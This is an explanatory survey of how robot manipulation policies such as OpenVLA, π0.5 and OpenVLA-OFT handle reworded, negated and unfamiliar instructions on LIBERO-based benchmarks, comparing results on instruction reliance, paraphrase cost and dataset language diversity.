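# How robot manipulation policies respond to reworded, negated and unfamiliar instructions

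## How robot policies are trained on language instructions

In language-conditioned robot manipulation, a person states a task in ordinary words, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and a robot arm carries it out. The program that controls the arm, called a policy, turns camera images, the robot's state (the positions of its joints and gripper) and the instruction into movements. Most current policies are neural networks that learn from recorded examples. In *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey of the field, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain that language is an appealing way to control robots because people who cannot program can use it to set goals, add constraints and make corrections.

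The appeal of language instructions rests on the assumption that a policy responds to what the words mean. But a policy can also succeed by linking each training sentence as a whole to one behaviour, reacting to a few familiar words, or acting on the scene alone. An observer cannot tell these cases apart as long as the sentence and the scene match the training data, but policies of each kind behave differently when someone rewords the sentence, adds a "not" or uses a new verb.

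### From a sentence to a movement

Most of the policies in this field are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a network already trained on images and text, mostly from the internet, and train it further to output robot actions. The pretrained network is called the backbone. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open-source VLA of the same name with seven billion parameters.

1. A camera takes one picture of the scene. Two vision encoders divide it into small patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers.
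2. A small network, the projector, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The instruction, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), joins them in a single sequence.
3. The language model processes the sequence and outputs seven action tokens, which describe how the robot's hand should move next. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains the trick behind these tokens: the developers divided the range of each movement value into 256 intervals and gave each interval one of the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary.
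4. The arm makes the small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again, about six times a second on a single graphics card.

Many newer VLAs add a separate network, the action expert, which turns the backbone's internal features into motor commands. It often works by flow matching: it starts from random numbers and shifts them in a few small steps until they form a plausible movement. The output is usually a chunk, a short run of consecutive actions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, write the general scheme in two lines:

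zₜ = f(oₜ, sₜ, ℓ)

(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁) ~ p( · | zₜ)

Here oₜ stands for the images at step t, sₜ for the robot's state, ℓ for the instruction, zₜ for the features and the a's for the next h actions. The paper's policy executes 12 actions in simulated single-arm tasks before it takes in new images. Unlike the images, which change from cycle to cycle, the instruction stays the same throughout the task, so ℓ has no time index.

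A handful of model families recur in the experiments on language:

- **OpenVLA** is the model described above.
- **OpenVLA-OFT** is a revised way of fine-tuning OpenVLA. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), it replaces the action tokens with a small network that outputs continuous values, and a variant, OFT+, also lets the instruction adjust the visual features directly.
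- **π0 and π0.5**, from the company Physical Intelligence, have about 3.3 billion parameters and a flow-matching action expert. π0.5 is the successor, with more varied training data.
- **SmolVLA** is a smaller and cheaper VLA.
- **VLA-Adapter** is a compact design in which a light connecting module links the backbone to the action output.
- **GR00T** is Nvidia's family of models, developed with humanoid robots in mind. Like π0, it passes the backbone's features for all the input tokens, images and words alike, to its action expert.

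### Learning from demonstrations

VLAs acquire their skills mainly by imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, the robot's state and the actions, and each recording carries a sentence that names the task. Training then adjusts the network until its output for a recorded image and sentence comes close to the recorded action. In its plainest form, behavioural cloning, the quantity to minimise is

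the average over all recorded steps of L( π(o, s, ℓ), a ),

where π is the policy, a is the demonstrator's action and L measures the error. OpenVLA's training computes the error on the action tokens only. Nothing in this objective measures whether the network has understood the sentence. The words count only so far as they help to predict the demonstrator's next movement. And since each demonstration shows a task being done, the data offer hardly any examples of a robot that holds still because someone told it to.

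Training runs in stages. OpenVLA's developers started from a pretrained backbone and trained it on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many laboratories and robots. They made 27 passes through the data, whereas language model developers rarely make more than two. A user then fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on a small set of demonstrations for one robot or benchmark.

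The standard measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. In simulation, a program checks whether the task is complete. If the instruction is to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put the bowl in it, the program checks that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside. Chen and colleagues ran 50 trials for each task, and *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) used 20.

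Success rates are an imprecise way to study language because a robot that drops the right bowl and one that neatly performs the wrong task both score zero. Chen and colleagues attached a classifier to their policy's visual features to test whether those features identified the current task. In one version with a weaker image encoder, the classifier was right every time, but the robot completed only 37% of trials on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated kitchen tasks. A failed trial therefore does not prove that the instruction was the problem.

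### The LIBERO suites

Much of the evidence on language comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and was originally built to study how robots learn one task after another. VLA researchers normally use 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten. The last two columns of the table come from *LangForce* (2026), in which Lian, Yu and colleagues trained a GR00T-style model once with the instructions and once without them.

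| Suite | What changes from task to task | Success, trained with instructions | Success, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the bowl to be moved stands; a second, identical bowl is present | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | Which item the robot must pick up and place | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | The whole task, with several stages | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | Only the goal, in a single shared scene | 97.4% | 9.8% |

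In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, the image alone is almost enough to identify the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains why for LIBERO-Object, where each target appears with its own set of other objects and can be identified from them. In LIBERO-Goal, the same bowl, stove and drawer stand in the same places whether the bowl belongs on the stove or in the drawer. Without an instruction, the policy can only guess among ten tasks, so its 9.8% success rate is what guessing would yield. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed language from a very different policy. Its success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, and no other suite lost more than 11.2 points.

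These runs measure how well a policy can perform from images alone. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested whether policies trained with instructions use them, by giving each policy another task's instruction in the same scene. A policy's instruction reliance is the share of its success that disappears after this swap. For OpenVLA-OFT it was 100% on LIBERO-Goal and 2% on LIBERO-Object, where the robot still fetched the right item 96% of the time when the instruction named a wrong one. The original OpenVLA had a reliance of 97% to 100% on every suite, including those that a policy can solve by sight. So a policy does not necessarily learn a visual shortcut when the data contains one. The reliance figures are upper bounds, because a wrong but fluent instruction can also mislead a policy.

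*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), an earlier paper, reported that OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite hardly changed with a blank instruction and concluded that the model in practice disregards language. The wrong-instruction test supports that conclusion for LIBERO-Object, but the conclusion does not hold for the model in general. The blank-instruction experiment found a significant loss only on LIBERO-Long, which is hard to reconcile with the model's 100% reliance on language in LIBERO-Goal.

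π0 reacts differently again. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". Success was 2.2% on LIBERO-Goal, as one would expect, but it was also only 29% to 43% on the other suites, where the scene could have settled the matter. The sentence clearly affects what π0 does there. The result leaves open whether the policy missed the meaning or merely stumbled over an unfamiliar string of words.

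Most current models do well on LIBERO-Goal with the original instructions. Chen and colleagues list 79.2% for OpenVLA, 91.0% for SmolVLA, 95.8% for π0, 97.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and 98.0% for π0.5. Small gaps between papers mean little, because scores for the same model can vary from paper to paper. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports 91.7% for OpenVLA-OFT on the same suite, and 96.0% for VLA-Adapter.

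### Why one sentence per task is a weak teacher

Lian and colleagues put the problem in terms of information theory. People who collect robot data tend to repeat one task many times in a fixed scene, so anyone who sees the scene can guess the sentence. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

Once the image is known, the information that the instruction and action share can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If the image determines the instruction, that uncertainty is close to zero, so the shared information must be too. A network that ignores the words then predicts the demonstrations about as well as one that uses them.

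Removing language also made little difference on two benchmarks other than LIBERO. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, Lian and colleagues' model scored 44.6% when trained without instructions and 47.8% when trained with them. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, Chen and colleagues' policy scored about 2.7 points higher without language.

LIBERO-Goal requires a policy to use the instruction, but only to choose among ten tasks. If the tasks are equally likely, the policy needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information from the sentence. It can use any feature that distinguishes the ten instructions, and a distinctive word or two may be enough. The training data pair each task with one fixed sentence, its canonical instruction, so the policy can't learn from them which features of that sentence matter and which it could ignore.

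In the original LIBERO study, Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with strings such as "Task 5", passed these through the same pretrained text encoder, and found no statistically significant difference in performance. They suspected that the encoded sentences had served only to tell the tasks apart. The result does not carry over directly to a model with a large pretrained backbone, because the policies were small networks that predate today's VLAs and the test used LIBERO-Long, where much of the task can already be inferred from the scene. Still, the experiment shows that a success rate can stay about the same when the instructions no longer describe the tasks. A score of 97% on LIBERO-Goal is evidence that a policy can distinguish ten familiar sentences, but any stronger claim requires testing it with different wording.

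### The language in robot datasets

In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) audited how varied the instructions were in four datasets from Open X-Embodiment (RT-1, BRIDGE, TacoPlay and Language Table) and in LIBERO. For comparison, they included ALFRED, a set of written household instructions, and SCOUT, a record of people talking to a robot as it navigates, along with text collections used to train chatbots.

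They measured variety in wording, meaning and structure. For wording, they counted distinct commands and words and checked how far a standard compression program could shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. For meaning, they compared numerical representations of the sentences and counted the verbs that occur with each object. For structure, they compared grammatical patterns and searched for negation, conditions, multi-step commands and requests to repeat an action ("again").

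| Dataset | Commands | Distinct commands | Distinct words | Negations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 | 0 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 | 27 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 74 | 0 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 | 26 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 | 0 |
| ALFRED (comparison) | 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 | 22 |
| SCOUT (comparison) | 23,000 | 8,795 | 1,631 | 122 |

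An audit found that fewer than 2% of the commands are distinct in every dataset used to train VLAs, against about 80% in ALFRED and 39% in SCOUT. These percentages are uncertain because the audit probably counted many commands more than once per demonstration. It lists 7.0 million commands for Language Table alone, while the whole of Open X-Embodiment held a little over two million demonstrations when OpenVLA's developers described it. Repeated counting would not change the number of distinct commands or words. RT-1 has only 577 distinct commands and a vocabulary of 49 words, so training on it repeats the same commands many times.

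Most objects in the training instructions also appear with fewer than ten verbs. In RT-1, the instructions use "pick" but never "move" with the banana, and they use "knock" almost only with cans and similar shapes. When an object nearly always comes with the same action, a network can predict the action from the object and ignore the verb. Wanna and colleagues raise this as a risk but did not train any policies to test it.

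Negation is almost absent. The audit puts it below 1% of commands, or below 2% together with conditionals, but the shares in the VLA datasets are far lower. Even as a share of distinct commands, the 27 cases in BRIDGE come to about 0.2% and the 26 in Language Table to 0.02%. The true number of negated commands may be smaller still, because the examples that the audit prints from BRIDGE are annotators' complaints, such as "video frames not showing". ALFRED contains actual negated commands, such as an instruction to slice a tomato without putting down the knife.

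Policies often fail when the wording changes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on reworded LIBERO instructions ranged from 51% to 82% across models. Wanna and colleagues present their audit as a description of the data and say that existing work has not isolated linguistic variety as a cause of these failures. They examined only the text and did not check whether the commands fit the images and movements recorded with them. A VLA's backbone has also been trained on internet text containing many synonyms and negations, so a construction missing from the robot data is not new to the network as a whole. Establishing the cause would require training the same policy on the same demonstrations with richer sentences and comparing the results.

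## What rewording, negation and new verbs each test

Changing the wording of an instruction either keeps its goal or replaces it. If the goal stays the same, a policy that uses what instructions mean should reach it as often as before (invariance). If the goal changes, the policy should pursue the new goal instead of the old one (sensitivity).

A policy that ignores language passes every paraphrase test because it does the same thing whatever the instruction says, so invariance alone is weak evidence that a policy understands instructions. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, which introduces the LIBERO-Gen benchmark, describes a "spurious invariance to semantic changes" in high-scoring models.

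Sensitivity to the instruction is not enough either. A policy can pass LIBERO-Goal by memorising its ten training sentences, but may then fail on a reworded version of one. A change in behaviour alone is even weaker evidence, because a policy that stalls at every unfamiliar sentence also behaves differently when the goal changes, without doing what the person asked.

### Three imaginary policies

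Suppose that a cup and a spoon lie on a table. In all the demonstrations recorded at this table, the person lifted the cup. Demonstrations of lifting the spoon come from other tables. Three imaginary policies have learned from this material:

- The scene-only policy lifts the cup whenever it sees this table.
- The keyword policy lifts the cup if the sentence contains "cup" and the spoon if it contains "spoon". If neither word occurs, it stays still.
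- The meaning-based policy works out the goal that the sentence states and pursues it with the movements it has learned.

The instruction "put the cup down" makes sense only when the robot is holding the cup, so the trial starts with the cup in the gripper.

| Instruction | Scene only | Keyword triggering | Use of meaning | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the cup" | Lifts the cup | Lifts the cup | Lifts the cup | None |
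| "grab the mug" | Lifts the cup | Stays still | Lifts the cup | Keyword/scene, keyword/meaning |
| "pick up something other than the cup" | Lifts the cup | Lifts the cup | Lifts the spoon | Meaning/scene, meaning/keyword |
| "put the cup down" | Keeps lifting | Keeps lifting | Lowers the cup and lets go | Meaning/scene, meaning/keyword |
| "tip the cup over" | Lifts the cup | Lifts the cup | Tries to tip the cup | Meaning/scene, meaning/keyword |

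No single instruction in the table distinguishes all three policies from one another. The paraphrase reveals the keyword policy but can't distinguish a policy that interprets "mug" correctly from one that ignores the instruction. The last three instructions reveal both shortcuts but don't show which one a policy uses. A tester therefore needs at least one paraphrase and one change of meaning in the same scene.

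Results from real policies are harder to interpret. A keyword policy that finds no familiar word in "grab the mug" might do the usual task for the scene instead of staying still, and so pass the test. A keyword policy that has also learned to link "down" with lowering passes "put the cup down". So if both verbs were common in training, a correct response to an opposite verb is weak evidence that a policy does more than match keywords.

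A policy can satisfy an instruction such as "pick up something other than the cup" by chance. If it grabs an object at random, it succeeds half the time with two objects and 80% of the time with five. Comparing how often the robot takes the excluded object with how often it would take it without the exclusion is more informative. A prohibition such as "do not pick up the cup" has a different weakness, because a policy that stalls at an unfamiliar sentence also passes.

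"Tip the cup over" also tests motor skill. If the demonstrations never showed anyone tipping a cup, a policy could identify the goal correctly and still fail. Its success rate would then be zero, the same as for a policy using either of the two shortcuts, and only a record of what the robot attempted would distinguish the three cases.

### Changed words and changed movements

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, offer a vocabulary for these differences. Their taxonomy, ★-Gen (pronounced "star-gen"), describes a task by its possible starting states, its instruction and a rule for success. A tester then alters a base task, and the alteration can fall into one or more of three classes:

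- It is visual if the first camera images change.
- It is semantic if the instruction changes.
- It is behavioural if an expert would have to move differently.

Gao and colleagues define 22 axes across the seven possible combinations of the three classes. "Grab the mug" is purely semantic because it changes the words but not the images or the correct movement. In ★-Gen, it falls under Language Rephrase, along with verb synonyms and dropped articles. "Tip the cup over" falls under Action Verbs, which is both semantic and behavioural. The taxonomy's example of this axis is replacing "pick bottle" with "rotate bottle".

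A verb new to the policy can thus fall on either axis. If the training data contain "knock the cup over" and the tester says "tip the cup over", the policy can reuse the movement it learned, and the new verb is a paraphrase. If the training data contain no demonstration of the movement, the same instruction tests language and motor skill together. ★-Gen does not determine which case applies, because it compares a test with a base task rather than with all the training data.

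The taxonomy also separates similar kinds of rewording. ★-Gen lists calling a carrot "the orange object" under Object Properties, because the policy must identify the carrot by its colour. References such as "the object in the sink" and those that rely on general knowledge have their own axes. All of these leave the movement unchanged but are harder for a policy than a synonym, so two benchmarks described as testing "paraphrases" may differ greatly in difficulty.

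The taxonomy has no axis for negation. The closest match for "something other than the cup" is Noun Grounding, where the target changes to another object already in the scene, as when "pick carrot" becomes "pick knife". Noun Grounding covers the change of target but not the difficulty of negation, which is that the instruction names the object the robot must leave alone.

Gao and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time. If "pick up the plate" becomes "push the cup", a failure could come from either the new noun or the new verb. By the same rule, "put the cup down" needs a comparison trial that also starts with the cup in the gripper, because otherwise the camera image changes along with the instruction.

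Gao and colleagues ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots, across 14 axes, and found that open-source VLAs often struggled with semantic changes even though their pretraining included internet text. The trials provide little evidence about verbs, though. In the comparison with 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policies, Gao and colleagues' benchmark covers 17 of the 22 axes, but not Action Verbs.

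### Measuring how much a policy relies on the instruction

One more instruction would complete the imaginary test. Told to "pick up the spoon", the scene-only policy still lifts the cup, while the other two lift the spoon. The wrong-instruction probe in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* applies this idea to LIBERO. The wrong sentence is the training instruction of the task five places further on in the suite, and the program still checks for the original task. Reliance, the share of success lost to the swap, can be written as a formula:

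reliance = (success with the correct instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the correct instruction.

For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial, that is (96.8 − 74.4) / 96.8, or 23%.

The wrong instruction is fluent and comes from the training data, whereas a policy may fail on a blank instruction, a simpler test, merely because the input is unfamiliar. On the Spatial and Goal suites, the robot could also carry out the wrong instruction in the scene it faces. On LIBERO-Object, four of the ten swapped instructions name an absent item, but leaving those out barely changes the results. On LIBERO-Long, none of the swapped instructions fits the scene, so the figure there measures how often a policy completes the usual task after an impossible request.

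The same paper measured how much worse the three policies performed on paraphrased instructions. One language model wrote the paraphrases, another checked them, and the policy received one paraphrase throughout each trial. Each comparison used 100 to 500 trials.

| Suite | OpenVLA: reliance | OpenVLA: cost (points) | OpenVLA-OFT: reliance | OpenVLA-OFT: cost (points) | π0.5: reliance | π0.5: cost (points) |
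|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97% | 38.0 | 23% | 1.0 | 27% | 1.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 99% | 15.6 | 2% | 1.6 | 67% | −1.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 100% | 36.8 | 100% | 10.4 | 100% | 7.2 |
| LIBERO-Long | 100% | 19.0 | 8% | 3.0 | 39% | 4.0 |

Paraphrasing an instruction lowers a policy's success only where the policy relies heavily on the instruction. OpenVLA's success drops on every suite. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the drop is distinguishable from zero only on LIBERO-Goal, where all three policies score exactly 0 when given the wrong instruction.

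Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If a paraphrase disturbs a policy no more than another task's instruction does, it can't lower the policy's score by more than that wrong instruction does. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, the wrong instruction lowers the score by only 1.6 points, so a paraphrase test there will almost certainly show little or no effect, whether or not the policy can cope with new wording.

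In other cases, a policy relies heavily on the instruction but loses little success when it is reworded. The wrong instruction lowers π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object from 98% to 32%, but paraphrases leave it unchanged. On LIBERO-Goal, a paraphrase removes 48% of the success that depends on language for OpenVLA, but only 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and 7% for π0.5. Policies that rely heavily on the instruction can therefore lose much of that success to rewording, but they don't always. The reason OpenVLA-OFT tolerates paraphrases better than OpenVLA is unclear from these figures, because OpenVLA-OFT also receives wrist-camera images and the robot's state.

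A paraphrase test also depends on the paraphrases keeping the original goal. One of the paper's authors checked 240 of them by hand and judged that 78, or 32%, changed the task, although the language model had approved them. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA lost 55.8 points on the paraphrases that changed the task and 31.8 on the faithful ones. So a policy can lose points for following a changed instruction correctly. The effect was limited here, because every drop in score stayed within its original margin of error when the doubtful paraphrases were removed.

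Neither measurement rules out the possibility that the policy reacts only to keywords. The paraphrases kept the references to objects, so a policy that reacts to "bowl" and "stove" could follow most of them. It would also fail the original task when given the wrong sentence.

### Why wording seemed to matter little in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, including wording. A language model rewrote the instructions in three ways. For "push the plate to the front of the stove", it added a remark about the burner, described the end result instead of the action, or replaced the nouns with descriptions, calling the plate a "flat surface used for holding food".

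Rewording lowered success by 25.3 points on average. Only background changes lowered it less, and moving the camera lowered it by about 62 points. The paper therefore called the models largely insensitive to language. But a 25-point loss is small only compared with the others, and losses varied widely between models. OpenVLA lost 49.7 points and π0 lost 33.2, while a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites at once lost 14.0.

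The paper gives three possible explanations for the apparent robustness: the policies generalise well to new wording, they react to keywords, or they make little use of language at all. It describes the keyword explanation as unlikely because a type of rewrite that replaces the keywords also had little effect. It reports two tests of whether the policies use language: the blank-instruction experiment and one on LIBERO-Object, in which both the instruction and the success check were switched to another item in the scene. For example, "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the robots still tended to go for the original item.

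The recordings matter because a policy can score zero either by keeping to the old task or by being confused by the new sentence. On LIBERO-Object, where OpenVLA-OFT's reliance is 2%, it scores zero because it ignores the instruction.

OpenVLA's high reliance on the instruction suggests a different explanation for its 49.7-point loss, which is that it uses the sentence but handles new wording poorly. Even OpenVLA-OFT seems more sensitive to rewording when its loss is compared with its reliance. It loses 33 points on average across the four suites when given the wrong instruction, and its 15.6-point loss in LIBERO-Plus is nearly half of that. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

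The abstract of the 2025 preprint of *LIBERO-Plus* states that models tend to ignore instructions completely, but the abstract of the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026 no longer does. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) similarly claim that current VLAs largely ignore language. They kept the table layout fixed, varied what the instructions meant, and found deficits in π0.5. The reliance of π0.5 on language ranges from 27% to 100% depending on the suite, so their claim fits it in some scenes but not in others.

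### What LIBERO-PRO found

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* cites *LIBERO-PRO*, another extension of LIBERO, as evidence that policies collapse under minimal rewording. But in the abstract of *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) state that the policies' outputs stay the same even when the instruction is corrupted. Confusingly, they write in the introduction that policies cannot follow slightly rephrased instructions.

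The benchmark changes instructions in two ways. A "semantic" change is a paraphrase, such as "grab the bottle" for "pick up the bottle", and each task has three paraphrases. A "task" change replaces the target or the action, such as "pick up the bowl" for "pick up the bottle", and the success check changes to match. Every action and object in the new task also occurs in the training set. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 trials per task with each of three policies. The table shows three of their LIBERO-Goal tasks, with success rates for the original instruction, the paraphrase and the changed task, in that order.

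| Original task | "OpenVLA" | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 98%, 100%, 0% | 92%, 94%, 0% | 96%, 94%, 4% |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 100%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 96%, 0% | 90%, 92%, 2% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 100%, 100%, 0% | 68%, 64%, 0% | 100%, 96%, 2% |

Paraphrasing the instructions made almost no difference to the success rate, but changing the task brought it close to zero. Zhou and colleagues describe the policies as stable under changed instructions and attribute that apparent stability to overfitting.

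The column headed "OpenVLA" probably shows results for OpenVLA-OFT. Zhou and colleagues' scores are close to that model's 98% on LIBERO-Goal, whereas OpenVLA normally completes 76% to 79% of trials. This would help explain why LIBERO-PRO shows a much smaller drop than the 36.8 points that OpenVLA lost to paraphrases on the same suite. OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points there, which is still more than LIBERO-PRO shows. The choice of paraphrases may account for the rest of the difference. LIBERO-Para, a later benchmark built on the same ten tasks, found drops of 22 to 52 points.

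On LIBERO-Goal, the policies must be using the instruction, because a policy that ignores it succeeds in only about 10% of trials. For the same reason, the observation that nonsense text leaves the robot's path nearly unchanged cannot hold for all ten tasks. A plausible reading of the zeros is that the policies recognise the ten goals they trained on, even in slightly different words, but cannot assemble an eleventh from familiar parts. The zeros may also reflect more than language, since a changed task can bring in different objects and require a path that no demonstration contained. In ★-Gen's terms, such a change can be visual, semantic and behavioural at once.

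Averaging the benchmark's results can easily obscure the distinction between the two changes. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the official protocol and reports separate success rates for altered objects, altered positions, paraphrases and changed tasks, but it also averages the four into one score per suite. In a suite where the scene alone reveals the task, a policy that ignored both the instruction and the exact look of the objects could score near 100% on altered objects and paraphrases by repeating a memorised movement. Even if it scored zero on altered positions and changed tasks, its average would be about 50%.

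## How much success a paraphrase costs

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use another model to find wording that makes a policy fail. The researchers gave GPT-4o a picture of the robot's scene and a short task label, such as "turn off light", and asked for instructions that would challenge the robot. They tried these instructions on the policy and gave GPT-4o the ones the policy failed on as examples for the next round. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with about 400 instructions written by people, the success rate of the 3D-Diffuser policy fell from 90% to 53%. On RLBench, whose instructions come from templates, it fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a Coke can fell from 76.0% to 30.8%. The researchers skipped the feedback rounds for RLBench and OpenVLA because the first batch of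 instructions already caused so many failures.

This kind of search shows that a policy fails on some wordings, but not how common those wordings are or which change in the sentence causes the failure. It can also produce instructions that no longer match the task. Karnik and colleagues list "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" under the task of pushing something into the drawer, but in their discussion they treat the same sentence as an instruction to open it.

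### Forty-three ways to reword ten tasks

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a controlled design instead of an open search. It keeps the scene and success checks of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and separately varies how the instruction expresses the action and how it names the objects. The examples below all reword "turn on the stove".

| Axis | Change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Added description (1 type) | "turn on the gas stove" |
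| Object | Synonym (2 types) | "turn on the cooktop", "turn on the cooker" |
| Action | Added adverb (1 type) | "carefully turn on the stove" |
| Action | Different verb (2 types) | "switch on the stove", "fire up the stove" |
| Action | Different sentence structure (2 types) | "go to the stove and turn it on", "turn on the stove so that it becomes hot" |
| Action | Indirect request (5 types) | "I need the stove turned on", "could you turn on the stove?", "may I have the stove turned on?", "is the stove heating up?", "the stove is still off" |

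The paraphrases fall into 43 types, most with about 100 sentences. Three types reword the object, ten reword the action and thirty combine the two. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the paraphrases, checked them, merged object changes with action changes and checked the results again. Of the 4,092 sentences that remained, 259 reword only the object, 870 only the action and 2,963 both. An average over the whole set therefore mostly reflects sentences that differ from the canonical instruction in both object and action wording.

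Kim and colleagues tested seven configurations of five models, using five random seeds for every paraphrase. Two of the models are new here, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (4.7 billion parameters) and X-VLA (0.9 billion). The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns split the LIBERO-Para result by whether the paraphrase keeps the original object names or replaces them with synonyms.

| Configuration | Canonical instruction | All paraphrases | Paraphrase cost (points) | Object names kept | Objects renamed |
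|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 | 89.4 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9 | 64.7 | 33.2 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 32.4 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
| π0.5, only the action expert fine-tuned | 78.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 30.2 |

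A policy's score on the canonical instructions is a poor predictor of how much success it loses when they are paraphrased. VLA-Adapter and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 score within a point of each other on the canonical instructions but 30 points apart on the paraphrases. Model size is also a poor predictor, since OpenVLA-OFT, with 7.5 billion parameters, does about as well as the smaller X-VLA. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks hardly changes how much success it loses, perhaps because each added task also has only one fixed instruction.

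The drop in success can exceed the range of 22.8 to 51.9 points. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) cites success rates for SmolVLA of 72.0% with canonical instructions and 4.5% on LIBERO-Para. In the paper's own test, the model scored 83% with canonical instructions and 8% on a sample of 200 paraphrases.

### Renamed objects and indirect requests

In every configuration, success is 19.8 to 51.0 points lower when the paraphrase renames an object. Both versions of OpenVLA-OFT still succeed in about 90% of trials as long as "bowl" and "stove" stay in the sentence, even if the rest of it changes. When the paraphrase renames the objects, success falls to about 40%.

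The division explains why OpenVLA-OFT lost only 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, whose paraphrases kept every reference to an object. On the part of LIBERO-Para that keeps the object names, the model lost 7.9 points. The corresponding losses for π0.5 were 7.2 and 9.1 points, so the two studies agree well on how much success drops when everything except the object names changes.

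Kim and colleagues conclude that the policies match surface keywords instead of understanding what the words refer to. OpenVLA-OFT's results fit this conclusion closely, but those of two other policies fit it less well. VLA-Adapter loses 32 points even when the object names stay the same. The version of π0.5 with a frozen backbone loses more from the other changes (28.6 points) than from also renaming the objects (a further 19.8).

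The tasks themselves also explain why the action wording has a weaker effect. Kim and colleagues point out that a tabletop robot has few actions to choose from, and only one that suits a stove, for instance. In LIBERO-Goal the verbs are even more redundant, because each of the ten instructions contains a different combination of nouns. Only one task mentions both "bowl" and "plate", only one mentions both "bowl" and "stove", and only one has "stove" as its sole noun. A policy could ignore every verb and still identify all ten tasks. The benchmark can therefore show whether an unfamiliar verb such as "switch on" disrupts a policy, but not whether the policy understands it.

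Success falls as requests become less direct. These averages cover all seven configurations and all ways of naming the object, so even the first row includes renamed objects.

| Action wording | Average success |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.7% |
| Added adverb | 70.1% |
| Different verb | 64.7% and 66.5% |
| Different sentence structure | 57.3% and 62.7% |
| Polite request ("could you ...?") | 64.2% |
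| Stated need | 58.6% |
| Request for permission | 57.3% |
| Question about the situation | 48.1% |
| Hint | 48.4% |

The decline is somewhat irregular. "Could you turn on the stove?" lowers success less than "go to the stove and turn it on", probably because the polite form contains the original command word for word. Success falls further when both the sentence and the object's name change. Average success is 90.8% with only an added adverb and about 71% with only a renamed object, but it drops to 30.4% when the instruction is a hint that also replaces the object's name with a common synonym.

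### Do the robots set out on the wrong task?

A robot can fail because it pursues the wrong goal or because its gripper slips on the way to the right one. To separate these cases, Kim and colleagues compared the paths of the robot's hand:

1. For each model and task, they took the successful trials, reduced every path to 50 points in space and averaged them into a reference path.
2. They measured how far each trial lay from the reference with dynamic time warping, a method that aligns two sequences before comparing them, so that a slow and a fast version of one movement count as similar.
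3. They set the threshold at the largest distance found among the successful trials.
4. They classed failures within the threshold as errors of execution and failures beyond it as errors of planning.

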